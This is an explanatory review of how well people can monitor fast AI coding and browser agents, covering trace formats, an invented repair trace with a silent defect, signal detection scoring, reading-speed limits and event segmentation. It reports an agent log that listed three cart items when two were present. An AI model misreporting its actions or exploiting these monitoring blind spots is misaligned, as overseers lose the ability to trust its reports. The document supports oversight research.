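# How Well People Can Follow Fast, Multi-Step AI Agents

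## What a human monitor sees and what losing track means

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal using tools such as a web browser, a terminal or a file editor. A person gives it a task in ordinary language ("repair the failing test", "order a pizza from this restaurant"), and the agent works by itself for minutes or hours until it finishes or needs an answer. The human monitor is the person who watches, approves or reviews that work. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Whether people can monitor agents well is partly a question for psychology, because agents act quickly and in long sequences, and jump between files, web pages and parallel runs.

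Most agents run the same loop. A language model writes a short piece of reasoning and a request to use a tool. The surrounding software runs the tool and adds the output to the text the model works from. The model then writes its next piece of reasoning based on everything so far. *Agent Trajectory Explorer* (Desmond, Lee and colleagues, 2025) calls these parts thought, action and observation. A step is one action and its result. A turn is all the work between a person's input and the agent's next stop, which may take one step or hundreds, though Desmond and colleagues use "turn" for a single step. A trajectory is the whole sequence of steps in one run. In *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026), the unaided coding agent made about 38 tool calls per task on a set of real software repairs.

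### What appears on the screen

A monitor rarely reads the trajectory itself, because the raw record is a mass of instructions, reasoning, commands and outputs that is hard to read. Instead, the monitor gets a trace, which records the trajectory in full or in summary. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes a coding agent's trace as containing the tool calls with their arguments (which file, which command), the results, and a running commentary in plain language, often with a summary at the end of the turn.

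When an agent uses a browser, the person monitoring it also sees pictures. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied one such interface, Magentic-UI, in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. A column of text shows the task, the plan and a line for each action, and the lines collapse into short summaries. A second panel shows the browser live as the agent works and keeps screenshots for later. The run ends with a final answer.

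An agent's text log can differ from what the agent actually did. One participant in that research had the agent add garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held two.

People see traces in three situations. In live watching, the monitor reads along while the agent works and can stop it. In step approval, the agent halts before a sensitive action and waits for the monitor to approve or reject it. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes how users choose, for each tool, whether the agent can always use it, must ask each time, or can never use it. In review, the monitor opens a finished run and decides whether to accept the result.

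A live watcher has to keep up with the agent. A reviewer can set their own pace but has the whole run to get through, and an approver may see a single step with little of what led to it. Review seems to be the common case, at least among programmers. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one company, and found that they rarely watched agents live and talked mostly about checking the output afterwards. The developers also set limits and drafted a plan with the agent before the run. The researchers suspect that live watching was rare because these developers handed over small tasks, which leaves open what people do with long ones.

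### An invented trace of 24 steps

The trace below is invented. A web shop in Berlin has a program that reports each day's sales. The program has 41 automatic tests, which check that the code gives the expected results. One of them has begun to fail, and a developer asks an agent to fix it. Berlin is one hour ahead of UTC, the world's reference time, in winter and two hours ahead in summer.

| Step | Action | What the trace shows |
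|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test | Runs all 41 tests. The daily-report test fails: the program cannot compare a time that has a time zone with one that has none. |
| 2 | Search | Looks for the failing test; finds it in test_report.py. |
| 3 | Read | test_report.py: the test creates three orders at noon and expects all three in that day's report. |
| 4 | Read | report.py: the report picks orders whose time falls between the start and end of a day. |
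| 5 | Search | Looks for the code that computes the start of a day; finds it in dates.py. |
| 6 | Read | dates.py: the start of a day carries the Berlin time zone. |
| 7 | Search | Looks for the origin of order times; finds models.py and checkout.py. |
| 8 | Read | models.py: order times have no time zone. |
| 9 | Read | settings.py: finds the line LOG_TIMEZONE = "UTC". Comment: "Order times are in UTC, so I will label them that way." |
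| 10 | Edit | report.py: labels order times as UTC before comparing them. |
| 11 | Test | The daily-report test fails: report.py lacks a line that loads the time-zone code. |
| 12 | Edit | report.py: adds the missing line. |
| 13 | Test | The daily-report test passes. |
| 14 | Test | Runs all 41 tests. The weekly-report test now fails with the error from step 1. |
| 15 | Read | weekly.py: mixes order times from report.py with others that still have no time zone. |
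| 16 | Search | Looks for other code that uses order times; finds export.py. |
| 17 | Edit | dates.py: adds a shared function that labels order times as UTC. |
| 18 | Edit | report.py: uses the shared function. |
| 19 | Edit | weekly.py: uses the shared function. |
| 20 | Edit | export.py: uses the shared function. |
| 21 | Test | Runs all 41 tests. The export test fails: exported times now end in "+00:00". |
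| 22 | Edit | export.py: restores the old time format. |
| 23 | Test | All 41 tests pass. |
| 24 | Reply | "Fixed the daily report. The code now treats order times as UTC everywhere. All 41 tests pass." |

The mistake is at step 9. The setting in settings.py governs only the program's log files. The shop's checkout code, in checkout.py, writes order times in Berlin time. That file appeared in the search results at step 7, but the agent never opened it. After the repair, the program reads an order time of 23:30 on a winter evening as 23:30 UTC, which is 00:30 the next day in Berlin, so it puts the sale in the wrong day's report. Every order in the tests is timed at noon, so no test fails.

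Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, call this kind of fault a silent defect. The code is wrong but passes the visible checks, and only close reading, reasoning or a well-aimed extra test reveals the fault. The errors at steps 11, 14 and 21, by contrast, are easy to notice and soon repaired. A monitor who relies on test results would accept this run, and several of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated passing tests as proof that code is correct.

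### Following a run and finding its errors

Losing track means being unable to say correctly what the agent is doing, why, or what will happen next. Error detection means noticing that a step or result is wrong. Suppose a monitor pauses the invented run at step 16 and explains, "The first repair broke the weekly report, so the agent is looking for other code with the same problem, and it will edit those files next." This explanation is correct, so the monitor has not lost track, but they have still missed the error. A colleague who knows the checkout code and happens to glance at line 9 could catch the error without knowing what the rest of the run is about.

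Real reviewers show the same split. In research by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable; one wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026) likewise lists taking over from a failing system and detecting its errors as different aims of oversight. Taking over requires situation awareness, while detection depends on whether the error is detectable and whether the overseer can identify it. The two abilities are still related, because someone who no longer knows what the agent is trying to do will struggle to notice that it has gone in the wrong direction.

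Situation awareness is a term from aviation and other work with complex machinery. The engineer Mica Endsley divided it into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. At step 16 of the invented trace, a monitor perceives that a search has turned up export.py, understands that the agent is widening its repair, and projects more edits followed by another test run. The agent's next step is fairly easy to predict, but the monitor would expose the fault by predicting what the shop's program will do with an order from 23:30, which requires knowledge that isn't in the trace.

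Psychologists who study how people follow everyday activity add three more terms. An event is a stretch of activity that an observer treats as one unit with a beginning and an end. An event boundary is the moment when the observer judges that one event has ended and another has begun. An event model is the observer's working picture of what is happening now, which they use to predict what comes next. Event segmentation theory explains when people replace this model. A reader of the invented trace might place boundaries after step 9, when the agent stops investigating and starts editing, and after step 13, when the first repair works. If the reader's event model includes the false belief that order times are in UTC, all the remaining steps will fit it.

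Researchers mostly use comprehension questions to measure how well people follow an agent. For the invented trace, they might ask "Why did the agent open weekly.py?" To test error detection, they might instead ask "In which day's report does an order from 23:30 appear?" Studies do not always separate the two kinds of question. Yan and colleagues gave 20 people ten excerpts from real coding sessions, half as plain logs and half in a graphic display, with one multiple-choice question for each. People did better with the graphic display, but some questions were about what the agent had done and others about where it had gone wrong, and the overall score combines them. To test people who are watching a run live, researchers can use an older technique from flight simulation, in which they freeze the run without warning, blank the screen and ask the person what is going on.

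An experimenter can measure error detection only if they know where the errors are. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people each complete six programming tasks with an agent whose code was correct, silently defective or visibly broken. They recorded whether each person resolved the defect, a slightly stricter test than noticing it, and asked for ratings of confidence and thoroughness from 1 to 5. People failed to resolve 43 silent defects, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5. Confidence ratings are therefore worth recording, but they don't reliably show whether someone has detected an error.

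Time is harder to interpret, because a fast review may be either skilled or careless. Yan and colleagues reasonably count quick answers as a benefit of their display, since the answers were also more accurate. But in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

### Hits, false alarms and a bias towards "fine"

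Counting the errors a monitor finds is not enough either, because a monitor who rejects everything finds them all. Signal detection theory therefore scores people on sound cases as well as faulty ones. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains the terms. For someone monitoring an agent, a hit is rejecting a faulty run, and a false alarm is rejecting a sound one. Faulty runs arouse more suspicion on average, but some sound runs arouse more than some faulty ones. The monitor rejects a run only when suspicion passes a certain level, called the criterion.

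Two numbers then describe performance. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average suspicion that faulty and sound runs arouse. Bias, written c, is the distance of the criterion from the neutral point between them. With H for the proportion of faulty runs rejected and F for the proportion of sound runs rejected:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84. A d′ of 0 means the monitor cannot tell faulty runs from sound ones. A positive c means the monitor tends to answer "fine", and a negative c means the monitor tends to reject.

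Suppose three reviewers each read 50 faulty and 50 sound runs (the figures are invented).

| Reviewer | Faulty runs rejected | Sound runs rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 (H = 0.80) | 10 (F = 0.20) | 1.68 | 0.00 |
| B | 24 (H = 0.48) | 2 (F = 0.04) | 1.70 | 0.90 |
| C | 24 (H = 0.48) | 12 (F = 0.24) | 0.66 | 0.38 |

B and C miss the same number of faulty runs, for different reasons. B tells good work from bad as well as A does, but objects only when very sure. C has trouble seeing the difference. A clearer display or more training might help C, while B mainly needs a reason to object sooner. The same distinction applies to factory inspection. Stanislaw and Todorov report that quality inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on, usually because their bias changes while their sensitivity stays the same.

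Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied this approach to people who check the outputs of AI systems. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, applied it to reading agent traces, though their overseers were five language models, not people. The researchers made the agent's account of its own checking more elaborate while keeping the recommendation and the evidence fixed. The models still caught nearly every planted error, but some of them rejected far more correct work; for the most susceptible model, false alarms rose from 58% to 96%. A change in the trace can thus shift the criterion without changing detection. However, the evidence against each planted error was always visible, so the experiment does not show how overseers handle a hidden error like the mistake at step 9.

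The measure d′ is free of bias only if suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for faulty and sound runs, which can't be checked from yes-or-no answers alone. The measures also require a clear definition of a case. In review a case is a whole run, and in step approval it is each request, but live watching has no natural unit. If each step of the invented trace is a case, the monitor who stays silent throughout has missed step 9, and arguably also steps 10 and 17 to 20, which build on it.

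## How fast agents act and how fast people can take it in

Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and engineers measure a model's speed in tokens per second. In English prose, a token is about three quarters of a word. An agent's pace also depends on its tools, because the model usually generates nothing while a command runs.

### How fast agents work

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) measured writing speed and tool time in logs from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. The logs cover about 357,000 steps from September 2025 to June 2026. For each step, the researchers divided the tokens the model produced by the time from the latest input to the end of the output. The median was 46.8 tokens per second for Claude Code and 33.9 for Codex. That time includes the wait before the model starts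 to write, which was about three seconds per step for Codex. A larger release of the data, running to July 2026, gives 55.4 and 34.0, but SyFI, the research group that publishes it, labels the measure differently, so Claude Code may not have become faster.

The median step in the original logs produced 214 tokens, or about 160 words. The model took a median of 4.9 seconds to write each step, and tools took a median of 0.1 seconds to run. Tool calls of more than a minute made up 4% of all calls but 85% of tool time. Someone watching live would see bursts of steps a few seconds apart, then a long wait while, for example, a program compiles. Half of all requests finished within 38 seconds, which is close to the 45-second median turn that Anthropic has measured. The mean was much longer, at 4.3 minutes, and the slowest 1% took about 44 minutes or more. Zhu and colleagues warn that the data reflect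 their own group's projects and habits.

Simpler agents can take even smaller steps. *AgentServeSim* (2026) includes recordings of mini-SWE-agent, a minimal coding agent, repairing real software. The runs had a mean of 57.5 steps, with a median of 52 output tokens and 0.2 seconds of tool time per step. At Claude Code's median speed, a step of that size would take about 1.3 seconds.

The amount of work an agent does per prompt also varies with the user's expertise. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, each prompt led to about 10 actions and 2,400 words of output. The averages were 12 actions and 3,200 words in sessions where the user seemed to be an expert at the task, and about 5 actions and 600 words for novices. So the people best able to judge an agent's work also tend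 to get the most of it per prompt. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) quotes the expert figures as if they applied to any user's task.

Faster services appeared during 2026. In August, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced speeds of up to 750 tokens per second for GPT-5.6 Sol, at first for selected customers. Harris's *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (2026) describes a mode for the newer GPT-6 Astra that writes up to eight times as fast as its standard mode and is available to eligible Codex users. TechInformed's *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a real-time coding model* reports more than 1,000 tokens per second for a smaller coding model, and VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026) reports 981 for the large Chinese model Kimi K2.6 on specialised chips.

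These are writing speeds, and tools do not necessarily run faster when the model writes faster. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the average request took 1.7 minutes of writing and 2.5 minutes of tool use. If the model wrote 14 times as fast, the maximum gain OpenAI gives for GPT-5.6 Sol, the total would fall from about 4.2 minutes to about 2.6. The time for short requests would fall by a larger proportion, because writing takes up most of it.

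Agents that operate a computer through its screen can still take a long time to finish a task. In simulations with OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use test, GPT-6 Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol took roughly 75, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

### How fast people read

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words per minute, with most people between 175 and 300. Eye movements partly limit this speed. The eyes stop about four times a second and take in about seven letters clearly each time, which gives 1,680 letters a minute, or 280 words at six characters per word, including the space.

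The comparison with an agent takes three steps:

238 words per minute ÷ 60 = 3.97 words per second

3.97 words per second ÷ 0.75 words per token = 5.3 tokens per second

46.8 ÷ 5.3 = 8.8 for Claude Code, and 33.9 ÷ 5.3 = 6.4 for Codex

While writing, these agents typically produce text six to nine times as fast as an average adult reads. At 238 words per minute, a person would take 13.4 minutes to read the 3,200 words that follow an expert's prompt. The model would write them in about 91 seconds at 46.8 tokens per second, or about six seconds at 750 tokens per second, not counting the time tools take to run. The 2,400 words that follow an average prompt would take about ten minutes to read, and the 600 that follow a novice's would take about two and a half.

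The conversion is rough because much of what a coding agent writes is code, which splits into tokens differently from prose and is read differently. Long and colleagues cite an estimate that agents write 140 to 200 meaningful lines of code per minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. That gap is similar in size.

### A simple model of the unread backlog

Suppose text arrives at a steady rate *a* and a person reads it at a steady rate *r*. If *a* is greater than *r*, the unread backlog after time *t* is:

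B(t) = (a − r) × t

At Claude Code's median speed, the backlog after one minute is (46.8 − 5.3) × 60 = 2,490 tokens, which would take almost eight minutes to read. If the agent stops after time *T*, the reader needs a further (a/r − 1) × T to catch up. A summary that arrives along with the work lets the reader keep pace if it shortens the text by a factor of at least:

c = a / r

For Claude Code's median speed, *c* is 8.8, so the summary can use about one word for every nine in the original.

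The lowest rate in the table below includes the time agents spent waiting for tools. In the original TraceLab data, models produced 186.9 million tokens over 2,783 hours of response time, an average of 18.7 tokens per second.

| Stream of text | Tokens per second | Compression needed | Reading time left after one minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents, tool time included | 18.7 | 3.5 | 2.5 minutes |
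| Codex, median while writing | 33.9 | 6.4 | 5.4 minutes |
| Claude Code, median while writing | 46.8 | 8.8 | 7.8 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultrafast mode, maximum | 750 | 142 | 2 hours 21 minutes |
| Kimi K2.6 on specialised chips | 981 | 185 | 3 hours 4 minutes |

These figures cover only what the model writes. A full trace also contains what the tools return, such as file contents. In SyFI's larger data release, the text that Claude Code's model works from grew by a median of 952 tokens at each step that followed a tool result, and the median for Codex was 515. An average adult would need three minutes to read 952 tokens, while Claude Code's model took a median of 7.2 seconds to write a step.

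Suppose each of the 24 steps in the invented repair of the sales report added 952 tokens and took 7.2 seconds. The run would last about three minutes and produce about 17,100 words, which would take 72 minutes to read. A person monitoring the run live could read only about 690 words in that time, so they would need a summary 25 times shorter than the full output. The table of that run has about 290 words, so they could read it comfortably while the agent worked. They could still miss the mistake at step 9, because the trace does not contain the evidence against it.

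### What the backlog model leaves out

Long and colleagues note from earlier research that developers frequently skim or ignore long traces. Skimming is often reasonable because traces are repetitive, such as when an agent opens the same file several times or prints a long list of passed tests. Most of such a trace isn't worth reading, but readers have to know which parts they can safely skip.

The model also assumes that the agent never stops. In the logs of Zhu and colleagues, the median pause before a person's next message was 1.4 minutes. The median request had one step that followed the person's message and one that followed a tool result. Two steps of median length total about 430 tokens, which take about 80 seconds to read, so a person could read everything the agent wrote for a typical short request in a typical pause. Large backlogs come from long requests. In the longest tenth of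 requests, 20 or more steps followed tool results.

Monitors also can't read all of the output, because 41% of the tokens Codex produced were reasoning, which is encrypted in the logs. This leaves them with less to read and a smaller backlog. But the encrypted text may include the agent's reasons for an action. A monitor would then have to infer those reasons from the agent's actions, which could take longer than reading an explanation.

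Thinking and checking also slow down a person monitoring an agent. If they spend half their time opening files or trying out the result, they can read only half as much, so the agent's output must be compressed twice as much. At Claude Code's median speed, the required compression rises from 8.8 to about 18.

A backlog can also outlast the run. Practitioners interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) said agents produced changes faster, and in larger units, than reviewers could meaningfully inspect. Some teams accepted working code and put off understanding it, a practice the researchers call comprehension debt. When a bug appeared later, some developers asked an agent to diagnose it because people could no longer understand the code. In the model, the next run then starts with B greater than zero.

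### Reading faster than usual

People can read faster than 238 words per minute if they need less from the text. Brysbaert lists five speeds that the reading researcher Ronald Carver proposed for different purposes: 138 words per minute to memorise a text, 200 to learn it for a test, 300 to understand it normally, 450 to skim for ideas and 650 to scan for particular words. Brysbaert doubts that these are five separate modes and finds evidence only for a difference between reading and scanning.

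In 1982, Carver also tested what happens when someone else sets the pace, presenting 100-word passages in print or as speech at about 80 to 500 words per minute. People understood a smaller part of each passage as the speed rose. The amount they understood per minute peaked at 300 words per minute and then fell. If that holds for traces, the reading rate *r* in the backlog model is not constant, and a live display that scrolls too fast would leave the person monitoring it with less understanding than a slower one showing fewer words.

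*So Much to Read, So Little Time* (Rayner et al., 2016) reviews the evidence on speed reading, which courses teach as a way to raise this limit. In one experiment it discusses, graduates of a speed-reading course read at about 700 words per minute, untrained people skimmed at about 600, and others read normally at about 240. The normal readers understood the most. The trained readers did slightly better than the skimmers on the gist of easy texts, but no better on details or on difficult texts. Speed reading is therefore a poor way to look for silent defects, which often depend on a detail.

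Software can also flash words one at a time in the same place, so readers don't have to move their eyes. Even then, according to *Does reading speed matter?*, researchers have not confirmed comprehension in English above 800 words per minute, or about 18 tokens per second. That is roughly half of Codex's median speed. Readers of flashed words also can't look back, which they may need to do when reviewing a trace to compare a late step with an early one.

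### Pictures and brief lapses of attention

People recognise pictures much faster than they read. The psychologist Mary Potter showed viewers photographs at up to eight per second and asked them to find a particular one. In *Meaning in visual search* (1975), she found that viewers given only a name for it, such as "a boat", recognised it as accurately as those who had seen it beforehand. They must therefore have grasped what each photograph showed in about an eighth of a second.

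People soon forget most of those pictures. In an earlier experiment, Potter and Ellen Levy (1969) showed people sequences of 16 photographs at different speeds and then tested which ones they recognised. People recognised more than 90% at two seconds per picture, but only a small fraction at eight pictures per second.

This suggests that someone watching a browser agent can tell a shopping page from a map in a brief glimpse, but probably won't remember the page a minute later. They are also unlikely to notice in a glimpse that a cart holds two items when the log lists three, since this requires reading the page.

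Another limit is the attentional blink, in which people often miss the second of two things they are looking for if it comes soon after the first. Raymond, Shapiro and Arnell (1992) showed people a stream of about 11 letters per second and asked them to name the one white letter, then report whether an X had appeared after it. They often missed the X if it came about 180 to 450 milliseconds after the white letter. People who could ignore the white letter did not have this problem, so the cause was attention rather than eyesight.

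The attentional blink probably matters little for monitoring most agents, because it lasts less than half a second and the median step takes several seconds. It could affect someone watching a log scroll past at hundreds of tokens per second, but that is too fast to read anyway. A monitor who is still thinking about a failed test may well miss the next step too, but that distraction lasts several seconds and is not an attentional blink.

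### Speech and video at higher speeds

Fast playback of speech is a closer parallel to replaying a recorded run. Audiobook narrators speak at 140 to 180 words per minute, but Brysbaert cites an early review which found that comprehension declines slowly up to about 275 words per minute and more quickly after that. Silent reading and the most efficient listening have similar speeds, as *A Lingering Question Addressed* also found. This suggests that a monitor would not take in an agent's words much faster by listening to a commentary than by reading one.

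Murphy and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in double time*, showed students recorded lectures at normal speed or at 1.5, 2 or 2.5 times that speed. The students took one test immediately and another a week later. Scores dropped little up to double speed but fell at 2.5 times. Tharumalingam and colleagues (2025) combined 24 studies and found a lower limit, with a very small loss at 1.5 times normal speed and clearly larger losses from double speed upwards.

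How well people follow sped-up material also depends on what they are asked about it. In a 1989 experiment that Brysbaert describes, King and Behnke shortened recordings by up to 45%, almost doubling their speed. People could still answer questions about short series of numbers and letters, but their comprehension of a formal lecture fell at any speed above the original. Someone watching a sped-up replay of an agent's work might likewise be able to repeat the latest command without understanding why the agent used it.

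A lecture also suits fast playback, because the speaker has arranged the material for listeners and often repeats the main points. An agent's trace follows the order in which the agent worked, and the reason for an edit may appear several files earlier. Double speed is therefore more likely to be an upper limit for replaying traces than a safe setting.

### Checking takes longer than following

Some old reading tests measured how fast people read while looking for errors. In the Minnesota Speed of Reading test, students read paragraphs of about 52 words and marked an awkward word towards the end of each that spoiled the sense. Brysbaert reports average speeds of 154 words per minute in 1928 and 130 in 1978. On a similar test with shorter paragraphs at primary-school level, students averaged about 309. The Minnesota test was also harder and longer, so the search for errors explains only part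 of the difference. At 130 to 154 words per minute, reading 3,200 words would take 21 to 25 minutes.

Checking code involves work that no reading test includes, such as running the program or looking up what a setting does. This work and the repair itself may explain why people in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment took longer on tasks where they resolved a silent defect.

In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), an experiment with coding tools, people who reviewed each file an agent had changed understood the finished code better than people who accepted changes automatically, though the reviewers may have been more careful people to begin with. The reviewers still understood less on average than people who had worked with a chatbot. Agent users also better understood shorter programs with fewer comments. This fits the idea that the amount of text matters, although comments are meant to help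 readers.

Some people notice that they understand less of the code they produce with a language model. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 33 people rated how well they understood code they had written alone and code they had produced with a model. Twelve rated their understanding higher for the code they wrote alone, three rated it higher for the code they produced with the model, and 18 rated it the same for both.

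None of these experiments showed people the same agent trace at different speeds. The limits on flashed pictures, the attentional blink, speed reading and fast playback come from studies of photographs, letters, ordinary texts and lectures, so applying them to agent traces is an inference. To test it, researchers could run a simple experiment in which they replay recorded runs, some with planted errors, at several speeds and ask people separately what the agent was doing and whether anything went wrong.

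## How people divide continuous activity into events

People group what they take in when they follow an activity, so reading speed is only part of how they follow it. Someone watching a friend make coffee sees the friend fill the kettle, grind the beans and pour the water, rather than several hundred hand movements. Psychologists have studied this grouping since the 1970s, mostly with films of household tasks. Grouping matters for monitoring because a person who can group 24 steps into three events has far less to keep in mind.

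### The button-press task

The psychologist Darren Newtson introduced the standard method in 1973. People watch a film and press a button whenever they judge that one meaningful unit of activity has ended and another has begun. The experimenter asks them to mark either the largest units that seem meaningful (coarse units) or the smallest (fine units), but does not define a unit any further.

Because these instructions are so loose, researchers need to measure whether different people mark the same moments. *The multi-angle extended three-dimensional activities (META) stimulus set* (Bezdek, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) reports this agreement for 150 films of actors making breakfast, exercising, cleaning a room or grooming themselves. The films averaged about ten minutes, and roughly 30 people divided each one at each level. The researchers split each film into one-second intervals and calculated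 the correlation, r, between each person's presses and the proportion of other people who pressed in each interval.

The number of presses limits how high or low r can be, so they rescaled it:

agreement = (r − r_min) / (r_max − r_min)

Here r_max is the correlation the observer would get by placing the same number of presses in the most popular intervals, and r_min is the correlation from placing them in the least popular ones. In the invented example below, the film has eight intervals and the observer presses twice.

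| Interval | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion of others who pressed | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| This observer | | | press | | | press | | |

The observer's correlation with the group is 0.527. Presses in intervals 3 and 7 would have given 0.949, and presses in intervals 1 and 5 would have given −0.527. The agreement score is therefore (0.527 + 0.527) / (0.949 + 0.527) = 0.71. Random presses would have an average correlation of 0, which corresponds to an agreement score of 0.36. Because a score well above 0 can still be due to chance, researchers have to compare it with the scores of shuffled presses.

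In Bezdek and colleagues' data, agreement averaged 0.51 for fine units and 0.41 for coarse ones, both reliably better than chance. People share a sense of where an activity divides, but any two will disagree about many boundaries. People also agree more about boundaries that seem clearer. In *The relationship between event boundary strength and pattern shifts* (2024), a separate group of people rated boundaries as stronger when more observers had marked them.

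### Fine and coarse units

The median unit in Bezdek and colleagues' films lasted 23 seconds at the fine level and 59 seconds at the coarse level. These durations depend partly on the instructions. The researchers encouraged people who marked few units in a practice film to mark more, and they later excluded anyone whose number of marked units was far from typical.

People divide other material at very different rates. In *Dynamic data visualizations as events* (2025), the units people marked in animated maps lasted about five seconds on average. In *Large-scale narrative events in popular cinema* (2019), Cutting and Armstrong asked students to divide seven feature films into two to six parts. Half of the divisions had five parts, and they broadly matched the parts of 20 to 35 minutes that film theorists describe. The students had several days and a written list of what happened, so they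 probably found these parts by reasoning about the story rather than by perceiving a change on the screen.

Small units sit inside large ones. In *What's Happening?*, Zacks and Tversky (1997) had 32 students divide films of four activities twice, once into small units and once into large ones. On average, a large-unit boundary was 2.5 seconds from the nearest small-unit boundary, compared with 5.3 seconds by chance. Cutting and Armstrong found similar nesting on a larger scale. In six of their films, 322 of the students' 353 dividing lines fell at a scene change, although scene changes made up only 55% of the entries in the written lists.

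People might divide an activity into units only because they were told to look for them, so researchers have also looked for signs of division in people who are just watching. In *The Shape of Action* (2011), Hard, Recchia and Tversky turned films into slideshows with one picture per second and let 40 students move through them at their own pace. The students, who had not yet heard anything about units, looked longer at pictures from event boundaries, and longest at those from coarse boundaries. Brain scans of people who are only watching a film also show more activity in some regions at the moments those people later mark as boundaries.

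### Event segmentation theory

The leading explanation comes from Zacks, Speer and colleagues (2007), in *Event Perception*. According to their event segmentation theory, people continually predict what they are about to see, and boundaries arise when those predictions fail. Their example is a man washing dishes:

1. The observer forms an event model from what they have just seen and from general knowledge of how such activities go. In this case, the man is scraping food off a pile of plates.
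2. The event model guides predictions. The observer expects the man to pick up another plate, because he has done so several times and seems to want to scrape them all.
3. The man scrapes the last plate and does something else. The prediction error, which is the difference between what the observer predicted and what happens, suddenly rises.
4. The observer drops the old event model and, for a short time, takes in more from the senses to build a new one. This period of change feels like a boundary. Predictions then improve, and the new model stays stable until they fail again.

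According to the theory, people also hold several nested event models at once, covering periods from a few seconds to tens of minutes. When prediction error rises slightly and briefly, they replace only a short-term model, such as "scraping this plate". When it rises more and for longer, they also replace a longer-term model, such as "washing the dishes".

Between boundaries, new information has little effect on the event model. This saves effort and keeps the model steady when someone walks in front of the observer or the observer looks away. But it also means a detail can contradict the model without changing it, as long as the observer's predictions keep coming true.

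### Applying the theory to the invented trace

Most of this research uses films, whereas a trace is largely text, but readers divide stories in a similar way. In experiments that Zacks and colleagues describe, readers tended to mark a boundary where the time, place, characters, causes or goals changed, and were more likely to do so when several changed at once.

The table shows a plausible division of the 24-step repair of the sales report. It is an inference from the theory, not a result.

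| Coarse unit | Fine units | What ends the coarse unit |
|---|---|---|
| Find the cause (steps 1–9) | 1–4: see what fails; 5–6: check how a day starts; 7–9: look for the origin of order times | The agent stops reading and makes its first edit. |
| Repair the daily report (steps 10–13) | 10–11: first attempt; 12–13: second attempt | The daily-report test passes. |
| Extend the repair (steps 14–24) | 14–16: see what else fails; 17–20: use one shared function; 21–23: repair the export; 24: report back | The run ends. |

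At 7.2 seconds per step, this run lasts 173 seconds. If people divided it at the same rate as viewers divided Bezdek and colleagues' films, they would mark about three coarse units and seven fine ones. The table has three and nine, so its division is at least realistic for an agent working at that speed.

The agent's mistaken assumption at step 9 that order times are in UTC would not change this division. Most readers would expect the agent to find a cause and then repair it, and it appears to do so. They would mark a boundary after step 9 because the agent starts editing, not because anything seems wrong. The later test failures would make them revise their idea of how much needs repair, but not the false assumption about UTC.

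### Boundaries and memory

If people take in more at boundaries, they should remember those moments better. Swallow, Zacks and Abrams (2009) tested this by showing people films and asking about objects that had been on the screen five seconds earlier. People remembered objects better if the objects had appeared at a boundary, a result also cited in *Attentional profiles linked to event segmentation are robust to missing information* (Kosie and Baldwin, 2019). They remembered objects less well if a boundary had occurred between seeing them and being asked about them.

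The second effect also occurs in reading. In a 2005 experiment by Speer and Zacks, people read stories in which an object appeared shortly before either "a moment later" or "an hour later". After "an hour later", they recognised the object less often and read a sentence that referred back to it more slowly. The delay for the reader was the same in both versions, so the jump in story time must have caused the difference.

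Event boundaries also affect memory for order. *Prediction error is out of context* (Güler, Serin and Günseli, 2025) reports an experiment in which people saw a series of pictures and later had to say which of two had come first. They were right 70% of the time when the pictures came from the same event and 58% of the time when they came from different events. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

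In the invented trace, the search results at step 7 list checkout.py, the file that would have revealed the mistake. A monitor who becomes suspicious at step 14 has passed two coarse boundaries since then and may no longer remember that the agent never opened that file. The evidence is still in the trace, but the monitor has to think of scrolling back. The claim that the monitor may forget is an inference from effects over a few seconds in films and a few sentences in stories.

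People whose boundaries match those of the group also tend to remember more. Zacks and colleagues describe a study in which older adults, some with Alzheimer's disease, divided films into events and then took a recognition test. Those whose boundaries were closer to the group's remembered more, even after the researchers accounted for dementia and general mental ability. Attentive people may simply do better at both tasks, so this correlation doesn't show that good segmentation causes good memory. An experiment that Kosie and Baldwin cite provides better evidence that segmentation helps memory, because people remembered an activity better if the experimenters had told them to divide it into events.

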